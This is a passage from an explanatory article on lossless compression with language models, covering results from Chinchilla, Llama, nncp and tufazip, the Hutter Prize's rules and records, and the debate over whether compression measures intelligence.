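| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 | 1,454.7 | 1,423.6 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

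The paper's abstract gives figures for Chinchilla 70B of 43.4 per cent on images and 16.4 per cent on speech, each 4.6 points lower than in the paper's table. Both sets of figures are better than those the abstract gives for PNG (58.5 per cent) and FLAC (30.3 per cent).

The small Transformers compressed Wikipedia well but made images and speech larger, sometimes more than doubling their size. Because they were trained only on Wikipedia, they assigned very low probabilities to the strange character strings that encode pixels. Chinchilla avoided this problem. Delétang and colleagues attribute its success to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from its context without changing its weights. Consistent with that explanation, compression rates improved quickly as the models processed more of a sequence.

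The best compressor by raw rate becomes the worst when its weights are counted in the compressed size. Its 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, or 14,000 per cent of a one-gigabyte file. With the weights included, the 3.2-million-parameter Transformer has the lowest rate on text, and LZMA2 has the lowest on images and speech. Compressing the weights hardly helps. On a Transformer with 38 million parameters, gzip and LZMA2 reduced them only to 92.2 and 89.1 per cent of their original size.

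A large model can still save more space than it takes up if it compresses enough data. Chinchilla 70B saves 14.7 bytes per 100 bytes of text compared with LZMA2 on the whole file. At that rate, it would offset its own 140 gigabytes after about 950 gigabytes of text. It would need about 4.6 terabytes to overtake Chinchilla 1B. The paper calls such models "general-purpose compressors" in its list of contributions, but says in its discussion of the results that they reach useful adjusted rates only on terabytes of data or more.

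Testing on terabytes was impractical, so the team studied the trade-off with small Transformers on Wikipedia files of different lengths. For each file, the adjusted rate fell and then rose as the model grew. The best model size was larger for larger files. Log loss alone does not show this turning point, because it excludes the bits needed to send the model.

### Vocabulary and context

Tokenization is a form of lossless compression because it replaces common strings of characters with single tokens. To measure its effect, the team trained Transformers on single characters and on vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 20,000 improved the compression rate of a 200,000-parameter model from 22.9 to 19.3 per cent, but worsened that of a 38-million-parameter model from 6.4 to 9.0 per cent. Larger vocabularies fit more text into the context, but make each prediction harder because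 there are more possible tokens. These rates are comparable only with one another, because the main experiment gives 30.9 per cent, not 22.9, for a character-level model of 200,000 parameters.

Chunking made the conventional compressors much worse on text, because they save space by finding repetitions far back in the file. LZMA2's rate rose from 23.0 per cent on the whole file to 50.0 per cent on chunks. It is therefore fairer to compare Chinchilla 70B's 8.3 per cent with the 23.0 per cent, which is still much higher. Chinchilla could also have used more context, about 10 kilobytes instead of 2.

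### How far the image and audio results go

PNG and FLAC were modest baselines in this test. LZMA2, which has no special methods for pictures or sound, beat both on whole data sets, compressing the images to 57.9 per cent of their original size and the speech to 29.9 per cent. PNG normally works on complete pictures, not greyscale fragments of 2,048 pixels, and the experiment included no newer format such as JPEG XL. Chinchilla was also at a disadvantage, because it received the pixels encoded as text and could not compress the lowest bit of each one.

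Chinchilla's training set contained websites, books, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some of this included images or audio encoded as text. Overlap with the training data is a bigger problem for the text result, because enwik9 is taken from Wikipedia, and memorised articles may partly explain the 8.3 per cent compression rate.

Cutting the speech to 8 bits per sample mattered a great deal. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested audio at 8, 16 and 24 bits. They compared FLAC with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model pre-trained on text, and with Transformers they trained on audio. The compression rates below are percentages and exclude the size of the model weights.

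| Audio | FLAC | Llama 2 7B | Trained on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 105 | 56 | 48 |
| LibriSpeech, 16-bit | 57 | 61 | 47 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 57 | 79 | 54 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 61 | 93 | 68 |

The text-trained model beat FLAC on only two collections, spoken digits and sound effects, and only at 8 bits. It processed audio in short chunks of 1,024 samples, which limited what it could learn from context. A larger version with 13 billion parameters did little better. The models trained on audio beat FLAC at 16 bits, where their files were about 15 per cent smaller on average, but compressed less well than FLAC at 24 bits.

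The lowest bits of a recording are mostly noise, which no predictor can compress. On LibriSpeech, FLAC uses about 2.4 bits per sample for DeepMind's 8-bit version and 9.2 for the 16-bit version, so the extra eight bits add nearly seven bits to each compressed sample. Discarding those eight bits removed most of the unpredictable part of the signal and made any advantage in prediction look larger. DeepMind's result therefore shows that a text model can find patterns in sound, but not that it compresses the recordings people actually store better than FLAC does.

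### Newer models and other languages

The text results have held up better. In *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on enwik9 with open models and the same 2,048-byte chunks. GPT-2 compressed the text to 16.7 per cent of its original size, Llama 3.2 1B to 10.1 and Llama 3 8B to 8.1. Llama 3 8B did slightly better than Chinchilla 70B with about a ninth as many parameters, though its weights would still take up 16 gigabytes. It also compressed Python programming tasks to 5.6 per cent and competition mathematics problems to 6.9, compared with 36.7 and 43.6 for gzip.

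On the complete works of Shakespeare, their results were 14.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B, although the two models were within a percentage point of each other on everything else. The larger model had probably memorised much of the text. Memorisation saves space if the receiver has the same model, but this result is weak evidence of how well the model would do on an unfamiliar play.

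Zhang and colleagues also combined each model with a simple predictor that counts the tokens seen so far. This improved the smallest Transformer's compression rate on code from 65.7 to 53.9 per cent. Llama 3 8B improved by only 0.04 percentage points, presumably because it already learns token frequencies from the context.

Results outside English are much weaker. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested Llama 3.2 1B on samples of about 100 megabytes in eight languages. It compressed English Wikipedia to 28.0 per cent of its original size, close to LZMA's 24.8. The gap was wider in German (39.0 against 25.1), Arabic (32.2 against 13.2) and a collection of simple Hindi stories (32.2 against 8.8).

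These figures understate how well the model can compress text. To save time, Haddadi and Teahan recorded each token's rank among the model's predictions and compressed those ranks with bzip2, instead of giving the model's probabilities to an arithmetic coder. A top-ranked token is recorded the same way whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.3, so this method discards the difference. They also stored the weights at only 4 bits each. With arithmetic coding, Zhang and colleagues got 10.2 per cent from the same model on the same Wikipedia text. The figures do suggest that the model predicts other languages much less well than English, but they do not show that LZMA would beat Llama with arithmetic coding in German.

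Another test consistently replaced each letter in English Wikipedia with a different letter. LZMA's rate did not change, because all the repetitions remained, but Llama's rose from 28.0 to 63.4 per cent. A person could solve such a cipher and then read normally, but Llama's in-context learning did not recover most of the lost compression.

### Sharing the predictor in advance

One approach is to assume that the sender and receiver already have the same model. The model's size then doesn't count toward the compressed size, just as the size of gzip isn't added to each file it compresses. Fabrice Bellard's *ts_zip* works this way, using a language model with 169 million parameters. It compresses *Alice in Wonderland* from 152,089 bytes to 21,713, less than half of what the conventional compressor xz needs. It compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes.

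Small sets of extra weights, each trained on a particular kind of text, can improve a shared model's compression. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text that language models had written. When the compressor and decompressor both had the extra weights for the relevant kind of text, the compressed output was half as large as with the base model alone. Software that chose the weights based on the user's prompt kept nearly all of this gain.

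Large vocabularies need a more precise arithmetic coder. Every token must get at least one unit of the coder's range, however unlikely it is. If the range has 65,536 units, these minimum shares take up almost half of it for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and even a completely predictable token takes about one bit to encode. With 2^24 units (about 16.8 million), such a token takes less than 0.003 bits. Tacconelli made this change in Nacrith, a compressor built on a language model with 135 million parameters, and reports that it removed about three quarters of the rounding loss. Nacrith also combines the model with adaptive predictors that correct its errors on the document being compressed.

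### Learning during compression

The other approach uses an adaptive predictor, so the decoder can rebuild the weights instead of receiving them. Bellard's nncp starts with a Transformer with pseudo-random weights, which the decoder can also generate. As it works through the file, it trains the Transformer on the text it has already compressed, and the decoder repeats the training. An earlier version guaranteed that the encoder's and decoder's results would match only on identical hardware and software.

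An untrained model predicts badly at first but improves as it processes the file. On the 100 megabytes of enwik8, nncp, which starts untrained, produces 14.9 million bytes, and *ts_zip*, which uses a pre-trained model, produces 13.8 million. On the full gigabyte, nncp compresses better, producing 107 million bytes compared with 135 million for *ts_zip*, because the longer file gives it more to learn from while the weights in *ts_zip* stay fixed.

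Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, combined the two approaches at the research company Tufa Labs. The compressor works as follows:

1. Before compression, He trained a Transformer with 34 million parameters and reduced its weights to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. These weights are part of the compressed package.
2. The encoder and decoder each copy two of the trained layers repeatedly to fill a 12-layer Transformer with 163 million parameters.
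3. This Transformer gives probabilities for the next piece of text, and the arithmetic coder turns the actual text into bits.
4. The encoder continues to train the Transformer on the text it has compressed, so the 12 layers develop differently. The decoder repeats the training, and both go on to the next piece.

Tufazip's compressed package is 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder and the initial weights. The finished Transformer would take up three times as much space, 326 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla 70B compressed the same file to about 83 million bytes, only 22 megabytes less, and that figure excludes its 140 gigabytes of weights. The difference is this small partly because tufazip learns from the entire file, while Chinchilla started afresh every 2,048 bytes.

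Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by this kind of full count, the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive of the decoder. It has no limits on time or hardware, unlike the Hutter Prize, which uses the same file. The table lists several of the benchmark's entries from March 2026 together with tufazip. The times come from different computers.

| Compressor | Total size (bytes) | Compression rate | Time to compress |
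|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322,630,796 | 32.3% | 1.7 minutes |
| xz | 197,368,568 | 19.7% | 1.6 hours |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 10.8% | 7.2 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 10.7% | 2.8 days |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 10.5% | about a week |

In March nncp ranked first, but the top of the ranking changed later in the year. When Tommy He submitted tufazip on 7 September, it came second, so the leader was by then below 105.4 million bytes. On 21 November, Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that a dozen hybrid compressors, none of which relied on a neural network alone, could beat tufazip. Adding context mixing of the kind that PAQ and cmix use to a Transformer can therefore still improve compression.

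Tsai (2026) reports an adjusted rate of about 18 per cent on enwik9 from existing language models without further training, and describes this as a new record. It is far better than Chinchilla's adjusted rates, but nncp had already reached 10.7 per cent on the benchmark with everything counted.

### Speed and cost

The best of these compressors are too slow for ordinary use. Downing reports that tufazip, running on two Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, needs about a week to compress enwik9 and about another week to restore it. Slow decompression is the greater obstacle, because people often compress a file once and open it many times. The xz program takes over an hour and a half to compress enwik9 but only 20 seconds to restore it, whereas nncp takes nearly three days for each because its decoder has to repeat all the training.

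Fixed, small models are much faster. *ts_zip* processes up to a megabyte per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, enwik9 would take about 17 minutes. Speed depends on more than model size, however. Haddadi and Teahan needed about 12 hours to process 100 megabytes with a one-billion-parameter model on older graphics processors.

Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues criticise recent papers on compression with language models for leaving out running times. They benchmarked existing methods, optimised them for speed and used current prices for computing and storage to model when the approach would become economically viable. The space saved has to be worth more than the extra computation costs, so the approach suits data that people keep for a long time and rarely open.

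## The Hutter Prize and the claim that compression is intelligence

The Hutter Prize pays anyone who can compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the previous record. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *Language Modeling is Compression*, started it in 2006 to encourage work towards general AI. The contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, explains the choice of test: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers". The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, goes further and treats compression ratios as measures of intelligence.

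### Rules and records

The contest began with enwik8 and a fund of 50,000 euros. In 2020 Hutter switched to enwik9 and raised the fund to 500,000 euros. An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a program that restores the file without any other input. Entries are judged on the combined size of the compressor and the archive, which includes the decompressor and any data it needs.

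The Hutter Prize rules allow each program 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of temporary disk space, but no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test, or about 50 hours on the prize's test machine. These limits exclude neural compressors such as nncp and tufazip. Entrants must publish their source code, and the public has at least 30 days to check an entry before Hutter pays.

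The award is Z × (L − S)/L, where Z is the fund, L the previous record and S the new one. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the record from 112,578,322 to 110,793,128 bytes. This is an improvement of 1.586 per cent, for which the formula gives 7,929 euros. The prize page rounds the improvement to 1.59 per cent and lists an award of 7,950 euros. The fund does not shrink after an award. An entry has to improve the record by at least 1 per cent, so the next winner must get below 109,685,197 bytes.

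| Date | Program | Author | Total size (bytes) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 (starting point) | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.04% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.38% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.59% |

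Rhatushnyak won all four awards for the earlier file, whose compressed size fell from 18.3 to 15.3 million bytes between 2006 and 2017. The eight awards for the two files total 37,895 euros.

The prize page still listed the 2024 record in late April 2026, and there seems to have been no award since. A newer entry, *cmix-obias*, speeds up the successor to the 2024 program and uses the time saved for a larger neural network. Its published description does not include a total size.

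### Tuning a program to one file

Every winner has been a context-mixing program in the tradition of PAQ. The 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, combines the predictions of 461 models, including a small neural network. Much of its gain came from using simple grammar. The program removes word endings, recognises types of word such as articles and conjunctions, and keeps several histories of recent words. One history leaves out articles and conjunctions, so the program can predict a word from the last few words that carry more meaning.

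Other improvements are specific to enwik9. The program rewrites Wikipedia's formatting into a form that is easier to predict and reorders the articles so that similar ones are close together. Orav and Knoll found this order by using a pre-trained language model to describe each article with 1,024 numbers, reducing those to a single number and sorting by it. They then moved some kinds of page, such as lists of articles with similar titles, to the end by hand. Only the order goes into the submission, so the language model doesn't count toward its size.

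The rules allow all this, and even allow a program that fails on every other file. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, expected that entrants would still write programs that learn from any text, because decades of attempts to write human knowledge into software by hand had failed. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, however, suspects that recent entries overfit enwik9, and points out that nobody knows how much of the winners' success comes from learning grammar, meaning or just formatting.

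The Hutter Prize can reward both learning and tricks specific to its test file, enwik9. The compressor in the 2024 entry takes up 441,463 bytes, or 0.4 per cent of the entry's total size, so it cannot contain much of Wikipedia, and most of its predictions must come from what it learns while processing the file. But an improvement of 1 per cent is enough to win, and a trick that works only on enwik9 can easily improve compression by that much.

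### Why the test is lossless

Mahoney gives two reasons for using exact restoration to test intelligence, even though people usually remember the gist of a text and forget the wording. First, anyone can check that two files are identical, whereas human judges would have to decide whether a paraphrase kept the meaning. Second, specifying the exact wording adds few bits. If there are 1,000 equally likely ways to write a sentence, specifying one of them takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, and every competitor has to include them.

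Ten bits is a lot in this contest, however. The 2024 record compresses enwik9 to 0.89 bits per character, so a 100-character sentence takes about 89 bits. Ten bits would be 11 per cent of that, more than twice the total percentage improvement since 2019. Extra bits that all entrants need do not change their ranking, but they make gains from better understanding look small.

Fraser objects that deep understanding makes a program bigger without saving enough bits to offset the increase. If an article gives a person's year of birth and age at death, a program that can add the two saves at most 6.6 bits on the last two digits of the year of death. Reaching the 1 per cent threshold would take about 1.3 million such deductions. Handling common phrases or page layouts better would save the same space much more easily.

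Mahoney concedes that enwik9 contains formatting tags, tables and user names that have little to do with language. Most real text is similarly untidy, and a program still has to model the language to compress the mixture well. But because the data is mixed, a smaller file is only weak evidence of better reasoning.

### Why the program's size counts

If the decompressor's size did not count, an entrant could store the whole file inside it and submit an empty archive. Counting the sizes of both the decompressor and the archive removes this advantage, because memorised text takes up space in either one. Mahoney considered testing programs on a secret file instead, but he wanted anyone to be able to verify the results.

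The same rule excludes large language models. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, gives the example of a predictor that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. That is 0.00125 bytes saved per byte, so the predictor must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. On enwik9 it would save 1.25 million bytes. This would earn about 5,600 euros if the extra terabyte did not count, but counting it would make the entry about 9,000 times the size of the current record.

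Mahoney defended the small file partly by arguing that a person reads, hears, writes and speaks about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. Mahoney feared that with far more text, a program could judge sentences by how often they had occurred, without needing to learn grammar or meaning. Language models have since learned from tens of thousands of times as much text, and they handle sentences they have never seen, so the fear was mostly misplaced. Learning from a human-sized amount of text remains a different and harder problem.

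Gwern's essay argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, because modern systems improve through scale. It proposes testing programs on future edits to Wikipedia. Models could not have memorised these edits, so their size would not need to count, though the organisers would limit their computing power. Entrants would start with the current champion's predictions and score only by improving on them. This test would suit language models much better, but it would give up the fixed file that makes results from 2019 and 2024 directly comparable.

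### From perfect prediction to the Turing test

Mahoney's case for the prize rests on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose a machine knows the probability P that people would write any given string of text. Let q be the conversation so far, ending in a question, and let a be a possible answer. The machine can calculate

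P(a | q) = P(qa)/P(q)

and choose its answers with these probabilities. If people would answer "yes" three times as often as "no", so will the machine. Its answers then have the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on.

Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant share a probability distribution P. He says that dropping this assumption helps the machine, since the judge will attribute some differences to ordinary variation between people.

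To answer the objection that people understand language but are very bad at compressing it, Mahoney divides compression into a hard task and an easy one. The hard task is judging which text is likelier, and people do it well. They know, for example, that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod". The easy task is assigning exact probabilities and reproducing them later, as a decoder must. People can't do this, but a computer can with arithmetic coding.

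The argument works for a perfect predictor but supports few conclusions about an imperfect one. Log loss is an average over all the text, and difficult questions make up a small part of that text. A program could get very close to the best possible loss on Wikipedia and still answer such questions badly. Mahoney estimated the entropy of plain English at about 1 bit per character, plus about 0.25 for capitals and punctuation. The 2024 record is lower, at 0.89, but the comparison means little because enwik9's formatting is easy to compress. In 2006 nobody had measured how well people could predict the file itself.

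### Solomonoff induction and Hutter's argument

Hutter's argument starts from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method uses every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. A 100-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program. The probability of each possible next symbol is the share of the total weight held by programs that output it next.

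A limit on the total loss justifies this preference for short programs. If a program of K bits generates the data, it always remains among the candidates, so the method gives the data a probability of at least 2^−K. The total loss is then at most K bits, however long the data continue. The method can therefore learn a pattern with little total loss if a short program generates it.

A file's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A self-extracting archive is such a program, though probably not the shortest, so each Hutter Prize record lowers the known upper bound on the complexity of enwik9. This is another reason to count the decompressor, since the compressed data alone is not a complete program.

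Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in a theoretical agent called AIXI. The agent uses the weighted programs to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each possible course of action, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In Mahoney's summary, Hutter proved that the best behaviour is to assume that the environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far.

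No computer can run AIXI, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, a short program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits and print it. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to l bits long, each running for at most t steps. Its running time is proportional to t × 2^l, and a limit of 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs.

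Patterns can also be too hard to find in practice. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with a modern cipher and the password "foobar". A very short program can produce the result, but it looks random to anyone without the password, and compressing it would amount to breaking the cipher.

Even in theory, compression is only part of what AIXI does. Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence by how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. A program that compresses Wikipedia has no goals and chooses no actions. The theory does support the more modest claim on the prize page, that compressing well is "closely related to acting intelligently".

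### Learning efficiency and understanding

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By this definition, a model that predicts text well after reading most of the internet has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence.

The Hutter Prize meets this objection better than most AI tests do. Any prior knowledge built into an entry counts toward its size, and every program learns from the same gigabyte of text. A program that learns faster also wastes fewer bits at the start of the file. But the contest is narrow, because predicting enwik9 is a single task. Chollet's own ARC-AGI tests have a similar weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract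 puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Another objection is that a program can zip a text file without understanding the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that a zip program does respond to structure, but only to structure in the text. The paper contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but only Brahe's compression helps make sense of the heavens, because of the predictions it allows. On this view, the size of a compressed file is not enough to determine what the compressor has understood.

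### Evidence from language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the connection on 31 publicly available language models. As a stand-in for intelligence, they used average scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of text, from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, and measured how many bits per character each model would need to compress it. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it, and gave every model the same context length of 1,900 tokens.

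The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a falling straight line. Scores differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points on average. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics result because those models had probably seen benchmark questions in training. All three scored better than expected from their compression.

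The linear relationship may not hold more widely. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding test with newer models. They then used a wider set of programming tasks and briefly trained each model to give answers in the right format. This time they found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, which means that each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. This pattern cannot continue indefinitely either, because no score can exceed 100 per cent.

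Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, added the cost of computation. They tested 56 models on five collections of text and calculated

(text size per token − loss per token + b)/log₂(operations per token)

where the first two quantities are in bits and b is a constant that makes models of different sizes in the same series score about the same. On mixed text, b is −24. Qwen3 8B covers 33.80 bits of text per token, has a loss of 2.868 bits and uses about 15.4 billion operations, so its score is 6.93/33.85, or 0.205.

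Models with higher information capacity on a given kind of text tended to be more capable in that area. On Chinese text, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 had information capacities of 0.05, 0.18 and 0.28. Models from the same three series scored 52.0, 61.1 and 83.4 on a set of Chinese exam questions.

But information capacity depends mostly on how much text fits into a token. Yuan and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 between the two. On the mixed text, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.178, well below Qwen3 8B, yet its loss and text size per token imply a compression rate of 8.6 per cent, almost the same as Qwen3's 8.5. Information capacity is therefore useful for comparing running costs, but it adds less than it first seems to the evidence that compression tracks intelligence.

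These correlations don't show that compression and intelligence are the same thing. Language models generally get better at both predicting text and answering questions as they grow and train on more data, so the two abilities would improve together even if they were distinct. Huang and colleagues tested models with different designs, vocabularies and training data, so the pattern isn't limited to one family of models, but all of them were language models that had learned by predicting text.

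Compression and intelligence stop improving together after pre-training, when developers train models to follow instructions and reason through problems. Yuan and colleagues found that this training makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the more sophisticated recent methods worsen compression the most. The information capacity of Seed-OSS 36B, for example, fell from 0.176 to 0.160. Developers accept the loss because the resulting models are more useful. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only models that had not gone through this stage.

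The pattern also fails to hold across different kinds of program. The 2024 Hutter Prize winner compresses enwik9 to 11.1 per cent of its original size, including the decompressor. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 compressed it to 16.7 per cent, even without counting its weights. Few people would call the prize winner more intelligent. It had the advantage of learning from the whole file, whereas GPT-2 started afresh every 2,048 bytes.
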